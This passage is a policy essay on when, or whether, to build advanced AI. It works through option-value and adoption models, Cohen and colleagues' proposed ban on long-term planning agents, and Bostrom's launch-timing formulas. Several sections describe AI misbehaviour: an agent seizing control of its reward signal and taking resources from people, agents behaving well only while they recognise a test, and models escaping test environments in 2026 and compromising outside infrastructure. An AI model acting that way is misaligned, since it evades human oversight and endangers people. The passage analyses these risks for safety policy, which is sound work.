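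A better approach is to drop the infinite values and compare the chances of ruin directly. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a one in 10,000 chance of extinction each year without advanced AI. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years is then 37 per cent. Suppose also that building the AI now carries a single 1 per cent chance of extinction but, if all goes well, cuts the yearly risk to one in 100,000. The chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to about 90 per cent, so someone who cared only about avoiding ruin would build it.

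Someone concerned only with extinction might still wait. If ten years of research would cut the initial risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, waiting would remove 0.9 percentage points of risk and add only about 0.1 points from the other dangers in the meantime. If the initial risk stayed the same, waiting ten years would only make survival less likely. So even for this person, the case for delay depends on what people achieve during it.

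### Option value

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Two 1974 papers introduced the idea into environmental economics. Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He found that planners who replace uncertain costs and benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* concluded that when an activity's effects are uncertain and irreversible, efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent.

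Suppose a new AI system has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 20 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of 200. Waiting would reduce the gain to 90.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 | 40 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, and build only if it is the good one | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200 | 32 |

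Waiting to learn is worth 72, compared with 40 for building now, because it avoids the loss and sacrifices only a little of the gain. A planner who looked only at the first average would miss this and build now, since 40 is better than nothing. If the planner learns nothing by waiting, however, waiting is worth only 32, so delay is worthwhile only if it produces knowledge. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise argues that there is "nothing to be gained by delay" if people cannot resolve their ignorance.

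Irreversibility matters because it prevents people from learning by trial and error. If they could undo the mistake after losing only 20, building now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, slightly more than waiting. They would learn by building and stop if it went badly.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the knowledge gained is imperfect. Suppose tests detect a dangerous system with probability s and never raise a false alarm. Waiting for them is worth 72 − 40(1 − s), which is more than 40 whenever s is above 0.2, so in this example a test that catches one dangerous system in four is worth waiting for. False alarms would raise the required detection rate, because each one might stop a safe system.

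Delay can also help if people use it to make the system safer, which *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* gives as the alternative to making a better-informed decision. If engineers used the time to cut the chance of the loss from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 200 = 75.5, even if nobody found out beforehand which case held. But the engineers would still have to learn how to build the safeguards.

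Economists have disagreed about how generally the irreversibility effect holds. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that Henry, Arrow and Fisher established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Later work suggested that it often fails when people can choose how much to invest and benefits don't rise in proportion. Narain and her coauthors argue that it holds in most of these cases and that the two exceptions they accept are probably unimportant in practice.

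All of these calculations need probabilities, which developers of superintelligence may not have. For such situations, Farber proposes a rule that averages the best and worst plausible outcomes, weighted by how pessimistic people think they should be. If w is the weight on the worst outcome, building now is worth 100(1 − w) − 200w, while waiting to learn is worth 90(1 − w). Waiting is better whenever w is above about 5 per cent. Someone can therefore favour waiting without knowing the odds and without adopting maximin, the rule that considers only the worst outcome, but they must still believe that waiting will reveal the danger.

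### Irreversible losses from delay

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. That includes deaths and other losses during a delay, so showing that building AI could have irreversible effects isn't enough to justify waiting.

The objection defeats a rule that forbids anything irreversible, but an option-value calculation can account for it. In the example above, waiting to learn permanently loses a tenth of the gain but is still the better choice, and would remain so unless it lost more than half. Deciding whether to wait means comparing what each choice makes impossible. The developer can still build after a two-year delay, but building now might leave nobody able to make any further choices.

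Waiting does not keep the choice open if a competitor builds the system in the meantime. Option value, like Gardiner's principle, is therefore a stronger argument for a worldwide agreement than for one developer's restraint.

### A model of gradual adoption

Some industries can wait to adopt a technology while others use it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of this choice. In the model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, the damage is greater the more powerful the new technology has become, and some industries will be unable to switch back.

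In the model, people learn from the passage of time. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance λ of arriving each year, so every year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. If the initial probability of danger is μ₀, the probability after t quiet years is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

In the main example, the initial probability of danger, μ₀, is 20 per cent, and if the technology is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of danger has fallen to 8.4 per cent, and after 40 years to 3.3 per cent. An industry should switch to the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The industries where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore switch first.

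The example assumes that half the industries could not switch back and that the yearly damage in an industry would be one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. The shares of industries that should have switched along the way, worked out from the model's formula, are these:

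| Years from the start | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the possible damages are large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Its potential for damage also grows faster, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up only a small part of them. If the damage from a disaster would be less than the value the technology produces, they find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

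They also find that companies will switch to the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each industry. If that is impractical, it could bar the most dangerous industries from using the technology until the risk is low enough.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, which explains part of the long delay. The model also assumes that years without harm are good evidence of safety. They are weaker evidence if the technology keeps gaining new abilities, because ten safe years with AI systems that cannot design a pathogen are little evidence that the first one that can will be safe. Finally, the model covers only the use of a technology that has already been developed, and keeping an AI system out of hospitals and banks would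 not protect the public from a stolen copy.

### Learning from use

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) objected to another assumption, that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, he calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harms show up only in real use. A laboratory can test a drug or a building material fairly well, but it is much less able to show how a new social media algorithm will change people's behaviour, or whether students with an AI tutor will learn more or stop trying.

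This example uses the structure of his model with invented numbers. Full use of a system for one period brings a benefit of 1, and there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does damage of 3. A single period is therefore worth 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05 on average, so using the system for one period alone is not worthwhile. But full use reveals whether the system is harmful, and people can act on what they learn in a second period.

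If they can withdraw a harmful system, they have a 65 per cent chance of a safe second period worth 1, so the expected total is −0.05 + 0.65 = 0.60. Adopting the system at once is then the best choice, even though the first period has an expected loss of 0.05. If they cannot withdraw it, they also face a 35 per cent chance of a second period worth 1 − 3 = −2, which lowers the expected total to −0.10.

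A partial start is better in that case. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of full use, x. If people expand to full use unless they notice harm, the two periods together are worth

−0.05 + 0.65x − 0.7x²

This reaches its maximum of 0.10 when x is about 0.46. Limited use of the system is then better than full use or none, because it provides some warning while limiting how much cannot be undone.

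More generally, Gans finds that the opportunity to learn changes the best initial rate of adoption. "Promising" here means that expected benefits exceed expected harms before anyone learns more.

| How people learn | If they can withdraw the technology | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if it is promising; perhaps faster if it is not |
| In a laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if it is promising; no change if it is not |

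His argument is persuasive for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. He considers these similar to the harms of earlier information technology, and people would still be there to respond to them. The argument does not extend to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Knowledge about that risk has to come from theory, contained experiments or smaller accidents that give warning of larger ones.

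Smaller accidents can reveal unknown faults. The security-test incidents of 2026 revealed a recklessness in Anthropic's models that the company had not expected. A pause on all use would have prevented the damage, but it might also have left the fault undiscovered until a more capable model showed it. This supports trying systems on a small scale where people can stop them and repair the damage, but not releasing a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

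## Should a system be built if it cannot be tested safely?

A small trial is unsafe if the system can escape from it, and its results are unreliable if the system behaves well only during the trial. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield argued that trials of sufficiently advanced planning systems would have both problems. They concluded that governments should forbid developers to build such systems.

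### Long-term planning agents

The proposal covers "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms that compare plans and prefer whichever they expect to do more for a given goal over a long period. An example would be a program that ran a company to maximise its profits over ten years. The proposal does not cover a program that only predicts what a human would write next, however good its predictions, because such a program does not choose words based on what results they will have.

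In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said the central example in current research is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to pursue distant rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to act in ways that bring more of it.

Suppose an agent's operators send it a reward whenever they approve of its work. The agent can earn rewards by working well or, if it is capable enough, by taking over the computer that sends them and setting the reward to its maximum. After that, it can improve its position only by making interference less likely. Cohen points out that the chance of interference never falls to zero and that spending more energy can always reduce it further. The agent would therefore keep taking resources that people need, and human extinction would be a likely side effect.

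This conclusion rests on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at working out what is going on in the world. It must seek information when doing so is worthwhile, and it must be unable to rule out that controlling its own reward would count as success. A takeover must also be possible. Cohen does not think every advanced system would meet these conditions. He says that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build them. In a prize essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he gave his own probability for each assumption and put the chance of catastrophe from long-term planning agents above 35 per cent. That figure is an estimate in Knight's sense, since there are no past cases to count.

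### The argument as premises

The case for the ban can be set out like this:

1. A long-term planning agent that is capable enough to escape human control would probably have a reason to do so, because people might otherwise interfere with its goal.
2. Nobody knows how to build such an agent so that it would decline the opportunity.
3. If a test gives the agent no real opportunity to escape, a good result proves little, because an agent that recognises the test can behave well until it is over.
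4. If a test does give the agent a real opportunity, the test itself may cause the disaster.
5. The disaster could be human extinction.
6. Nobody should create a danger of that size without good evidence that it is under control.

Therefore, developers should not be permitted to build such agents until they can get that evidence.

The sixth premise is a moral claim, a precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on developers. Someone could accept all the claims about AI and still reject this premise.

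The third premise applies only to good results. An agent that tries to break out of a simulated office has shown that it is dangerous. How much a clean result proves depends on how often a dangerous agent would also get one. Suppose a developer starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that its agent is dangerous, and a safe agent always passes the test. If a dangerous agent would pass 5 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the suspicion to

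(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8)

or about 1.2 per cent. If a dangerous agent would pass 90 per cent of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 18 per cent. Cohen expects simulated tests to work on weaker agents and then stop working, so years of published successes would be poor evidence about the first agent able to recognise them. Some current models already recognise some tests.

In a 2024 report on AI evaluations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concluded that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of ability, but that developers can't rely on them alone to ensure safety.

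The security-test incidents of 2026 make the fourth premise easier to believe. Besides the Anthropic cases, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts. None of these incidents came close to the disaster in the fifth premise, but they show that developers can give a model a real opportunity to do harm while believing it is only simulated.

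### What the ban would control

Cohen and colleagues want to ban these agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. Regulators would list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, estimate how much training could produce them, and forbid long-term planning agents with that much training. The rule's main advantage over a capability threshold is that it takes effect before the hazard exists and does not depend on testing a finished system.

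The ban needs a stand-in for ability, and Cohen suggests the number of arithmetic operations used in training. He calls this measure crude and places the line only roughly, somewhere between 10 to the power of "20 something" and 10 to the power of "30 something". Systems below the line would be exempt, as would programs that purely imitate people. He accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems, and says research into the difference between safe and dangerous agents could reduce how many it stops. For other countries, he proposes treaties or limits on their access to the necessary hardware.

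The number of operations used to train a model is easy to estimate. A common approximation is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable values and was trained on 15 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

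In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) finds the case for the ban compelling but thinks this is the wrong measure. Much of an agent's ability to plan now comes from computation during use, when the agent searches through possible courses of action. Two people can run the same model, one for a few seconds and the other for weeks. Limiting computation during use would not work well either, because agents can store results for later or divide the search among many copies.

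Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. In the simplest version, the agent may take T actions if experience has shown that sequences of T − 1 carry very low risk. Regulators could enforce this without measuring the state of the world, since an agent can record its own actions. But the rule has the same weakness as marginal risk with a moving baseline, because the limit can rise one action at a time to a million without anyone having judged whether a million is safe. Experience with one model may also be a poor guide to what a stronger one would do with the same number of actions.

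The exemption for imitators has become less useful too. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose abilities came from imitating human text. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning to make their models better at long tasks, so the leading systems are now closer to the kind he would restrict.

### Perrow and accidents nobody can foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued for abandoning some technologies, and his argument did not assume that they had goals. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described two features that together make serious accidents inevitable. One is complexity, where parts interact in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. The other is tight coupling, where each failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene.

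His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but the control-room indicator showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Nobody had foreseen this combination of faults, though each was minor and foreseeable on its own.

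Perrow thought that adding safety devices often made matters worse by adding complexity. In his view, such plants need operators who are free to improvise because the plants are complex, but also strict central control because they are tightly coupled, and he doubted that an organisation could provide both. He then weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what would be lost by doing without it. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted genetic engineering, and kept air travel and chemical plants with improvements.

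A large neural network easily meets Perrow's standard for complexity. How tightly it is coupled depends on its use. Someone who thinks over a chatbot's advice can catch a mistake, but thousands of agents changing one another's software at machine speed leave no time to catch one. Perrow's argument therefore supports keeping delays and human checks between AI and critical systems. It supports giving up a system only if that system could cause a catastrophe and would be useless with those delays.

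Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, denied that serious accidents were inevitable. They studied air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and other "high-reliability organisations", which ran complex and dangerous operations with very few disasters. On a carrier's flight deck, sailors follow the chain of command in routine work. When something goes wrong, authority passes to whoever understands the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This suggests that an organisation can combine central control with improvisation.

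The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found that Perrow's fitted the record better. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

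AI companies could copy some of the carriers' habits, such as letting any employee halt a training run, but they have less reason to expect the same results. A carrier's crew lands similar aircraft thousands of times and knows what a crash looks like, while AI developers replace their models every few months and sometimes discover a fault only after it has done damage.

### A single attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue more broadly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that researchers can test a method for controlling superintelligence only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the method must then work on a system strong enough to do so. If it fails, nobody will be left to correct it. They compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they cannot reproduce everything it will meet in space or go out and repair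 it. Engineers still lose probes, even though they understand the physics far better than anyone understands AI.

Cohen and his coauthors would let developers proceed once science can show that an agent is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful, because any such science would have been checked only on weaker systems. They want a worldwide halt.

The answer depends largely on how much the first dangerous system differs from the one before it. If abilities grow in small steps and each generation has the next one's faults in a milder form, developers get many chances to practise handling those faults before they become dangerous. The security-test incidents give some support to both sides, since Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same faults but had not expected such severe ones.

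The argument also assumes that the first serious takeover attempt would succeed. An agent might instead overestimate its strength and lose, and people would survive with strong evidence of the danger. That possibility weakens the claim that developers would have only one attempt at building such a system safely, but it does not make it reasonable to rely on the agent's incompetence.

### Wildavsky and learning from error

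The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the sixth premise, that evidence of safety must come before the danger. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he criticised what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. He thought people could not follow this rule because the same thing is often both safe and dangerous. Jogging raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall, and nobody could have learned this by forbidding people to run. In his view, societies become safer by making many small mistakes, correcting them, and building up the wealth and knowledge to cope with surprises.

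He would have found the argument about testing alarming for another reason: if people can learn whether an agent is safe only by building it, a ban preserves the ignorance that justified it. Cohen would answer that theory and research on weaker agents can continue. It is uncertain whether this work can ever produce enough knowledge, and if it cannot, the proposal's temporary ban becomes permanent.

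Wildavsky's argument, like Gans's case for learning from use, depends on people surviving their mistakes. La Porte and his colleagues noted that the organisations they studied could not learn this way about their worst accidents, because one such accident might leave no chance to try again. Wildavsky allowed for prevention where people can predict a danger well and know how to avoid it. People can describe the danger from superintelligence but cannot predict it well, so the case for prevention is weak by his test. But his alternative of learning from mistakes fails if the disaster in the fifth premise happens. His argument is much stronger against a ban on small experiments with weak agents, but Cohen does not propose one.

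### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny the first premise, or at least deny that it will ever apply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider superintelligence, as usually imagined, incoherent. They think an AI system's power depends largely on what people connect it to and allow it to do, and that it cannot remove those limits by improving its own design.

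Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that people can control an AI system even if its aims differ from those its developers intended, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". It also argues that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, so governments have many chances to intervene after development.

The incidents of 2026 count against separating development from deployment too sharply, since the models did their damage in tests, before or apart from any ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test connected to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that better isolation would have prevented the harm. That is probably true of these cases, but it means that control has to begin during development and depends on staff configuring every test correctly.

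*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's response for the AI Futures Project, rejects the underlying forecast. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable of things now assumed to be beyond it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the system, such as institutions and limited access to physical resources. An agent might get around these obstacles if it could persuade or deceive the people who control the institutions and resources, so the dispute still depends on how capable an agent can become.

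In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it rests on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They favour resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, governments could guard against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which works whether or not the attacker used AI. Preventing the spread of capable models depends on a single barrier, which could fail if training them becomes cheaper.

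That essay is about misuse, and its objections only partly fit a ban on long-term planning agents. The ban does rest on a harm that has not happened. But it would restrict the developer who creates the hazard, whereas a limit on a chatbot's release restricts one company because of what someone else might do. A legislature could also pass the ban in the ordinary way, so by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria it is less extraordinary than it first appears. Their point about the single barrier applies in full, because one country or laboratory could undo the ban by ignoring it.

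Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position closer to the middle. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations can change. They criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI's progress for safety, though they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They also plan regular tests of how well agents handle long, open-ended work. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers leading agents had produced, which suggests that those agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. This finding is relevant to when a ban would need to apply, but much less to whether it should apply to later systems.

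Resilience and the ban can support each other. Cohen said that people might build a world in which escaping control takes more intelligence, or sleepwalk into one where it takes barely more than human intelligence. If computer networks and laboratories were well defended, an agent would need more ability to be dangerous, so the ban would have to cover less. But these defences would be a poor substitute for the ban if an agent could still get past them.

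### Building something else

A developer who accepts all six premises can still build systems that the argument does not cover. Cohen helped to design one, an agent that works inside a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes and seeks reward only within the current one. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand that its advice will affect the outside world, but nothing there can change the reward it seeks, so it has no reason to interfere. The design removes the motive in the first premise, but it is inconvenient for businesses that want fast, constant contact with customers and markets.

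Bengio and his coauthors go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and propose a system that is not an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would form hypotheses about the world and use them to estimate the probability of various answers to a question. It would have no goals of its own and carry out no plans. They single out long-term planning because they expect any plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and take a long time. A Scientist AI could help with research. It could also safeguard an ordinary agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

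In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that a powerful enough system for forming hypotheses would probably form some about itself. It might also behave as though it had persistent goals where its picture of the world was wrong. A simpler difficulty is that someone could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI which action would best achieve some aim and have a program carry out the answers. Together, the two would be a long-term planning agent, so the safer design still needs rules about what people may build with it.

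The design is still a research programme, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to pursue it. LawZero lists Cohen among its people and describes him as searching, "with some success", for agents to which the assumptions behind his own warning do not apply.

Formal guarantees offer a way to meet the sixth premise without relying on tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio and Russell, proposes that developers supply a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a precise rule about what must not happen, and a proof that the system obeys the rule within the model. For a program that balances an electricity grid, the model would describe the power lines and the rule might forbid overloading any of them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme to develop the approach.

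Writing the proof used to be a large part of the difficulty, as the 20 person-years spent on seL4 show, but AI systems can now do much of that work. Building the model and stating what to prove are harder. A proof covers only what the model includes, so a grid controller with a perfect proof can still fail if a storm does something the engineers left out. For a general-purpose agent, the model would have to include the people the agent talks to and anything it might persuade them to do. Guarantees are therefore much more realistic for systems with one well-understood job than for the general planners that Cohen and his coauthors would forbid.

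## What does restraint cost, and what risks does it create?

Holding back a dangerous AI system also withholds the good it might have done. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates this loss only for people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that served human interests could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. He leaves future generations for later work and adds that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

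### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and L₁ the average if the launch succeeds. Launching gives people (1 − x)L₁ years on average, so it lengthens their lives if

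(1 − x)L₁ > L₀

which is the same as

x < 1 − L₀/L₁

He sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between worldwide life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). For L₁, he assumes that medicine would give everyone the same yearly chance of dying as healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. The limit on x is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

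The limit is much lower if people gain fewer years or care less about distant ones:

| Average years left after a successful launch | How people value future years | Launching beats never launching if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | All equally | 97% |
| 1,400 | Each extra year adds a little less | 93% |
| 1,400 | 3% less for each year they must wait | 44% |
| 60 | All equally | 33% |
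| 60 | 3% less for each year they must wait | 15% |

Bostrom considers the gain to 60 years for a world in which medicine fails to stop ageing. The 3 per cent discount, his middle value, has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to everyone's yearly chance of dying, before and after the launch, which makes the later centuries nearly worthless. The second row uses his figure for how quickly extra years lose value.

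Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* recounts a 2024 survey by the researcher Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent. The average estimate was between 15 and 20 per cent. On those estimates, launching is better than never launching in every row of the table except perhaps the last, but hardly anyone has to choose between launching now and never launching.

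### The best time to launch

If safety research reduces the risk, waiting to launch superintelligence may be better than launching it immediately or never. In Bostrom's timing model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch, and the chance that launching causes a catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year.

Suppose the risk now stands at 20 per cent. During a year's delay 2.5 per cent of people die, and 80 per cent of them would have gained a very long life from an immediate launch. The delay therefore costs about 2 per cent of people that life, and it is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 2 percentage points. The best time to launch is when the yearly fall in risk no longer covers the yearly loss:

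t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which it falls (0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent a year), and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Fall in risk each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
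|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Very fast research soon makes the risk low enough to proceed, while very slow research hardly reduces it, and people die during the wait.

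Discounting lengthens the wait, because distant centuries count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. With a 3 per cent discount, the 9-year wait in the table becomes 11 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the wait drops to about 7 years. Diminishing value also lengthens the wait, because it makes people less willing to gamble the years they already expect to have. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately.

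Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of waiting, because it assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is under 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The model also gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, but most deaths are among the old, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, uses 0.75 per cent and suspects that Bostrom's figure is much too high. At 0.75 per cent, the 9-year wait becomes 20 years, and people should launch when the risk reaches 6 per cent instead of 19. The best answer for people now alive is somewhere between the two, since their death rate will rise as they age.

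### A short pause late in development

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a superintelligence exists, because researchers can then examine it directly and use its abilities to help them. Before that, they can study only weaker systems. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

A pause at that late stage reduces risk much more than an equally long pause now. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then wait a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of them, even speeding up the early work is beneficial.

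He also lets safety tests change the launch date. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 per cent of the time, so developers launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures.

Both parts of this advice assume that developers can safely keep the system in a laboratory. In Bostrom's model, catastrophe can come only from launching the system. If Cohen and his coauthors are right about testing capable agents, catastrophe could also come during the pause, and repeatedly passing tests would be little evidence that the system is safe. Developers could avoid this problem by pausing just before the system becomes that capable, but they would lose much of the benefit of studying the finished system.

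### Whose interests count

In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, because so many people might live in the future. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom now counts only people who are already alive. Häggström accuses him of writing a paper that seems to recommend speed while leaving himself able to tell critics that he only worked out what one moral view implies.

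Philosophers routinely work out what a view implies, and Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle. But readers who remember the surgery analogy and forget the restriction will be badly misled, because a patient risks only their own life, while extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

Carlsmith calls it a glaring moral omission to ignore them. He applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole, and puts the annual chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. If a safe superintelligence would remove those dangers completely, using 0.1 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent in Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait from 9 years to 38, and the launch should come only when its risk is below 1 per cent. Safety research may not progress steadily for that long, and Carlsmith concludes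 only that at least a few years of delay, and possibly many more, would be worthwhile.

One defence of Bostrom's restriction is that governments already spend far more on living people than on anyone who might be born in a thousand years. That shows that voters give future people less weight, but they could still care whether there are any.

Häggström also doubts that people alive today want what the model assumes. He expects that if they were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they believed such a life was possible. Carlsmith adds that people plainly aren't obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, as they should be if Bostrom had described their interests correctly.

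### Consent

Häggström would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches a superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. This suggests that developers do not have majority consent now, but the figure covers only Americans and measures their opinion of AI's speed, not whether they would consent to superintelligence.

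A vote would also have to settle a conflict between the old and the young. Suppose the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. By Bostrom's formula, a launch at 48 per cent risk is best for someone who expects to live another 10 years, and a launch at 13 per cent is best for someone who expects to live another 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

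If a majority chooses to wait, some people will die without a treatment that might have saved them. It seems worse for a few developers to launch a system that may kill people who refused the risk, for the reason Buchak gave in her example of the broken seat belts. Her argument is weaker, though, if the people put at risk already need treatment, like passengers on their way to hospital.

### Other dangers during a delay

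Delay leaves people exposed for longer to any other danger that a superintelligence would have removed. Let p be the chance that launching now would end in catastrophe, and b the yearly chance of a different catastrophe that a safe superintelligence would prevent. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, another year's delay is worthwhile if

the year's fall in p > b(1 − p)

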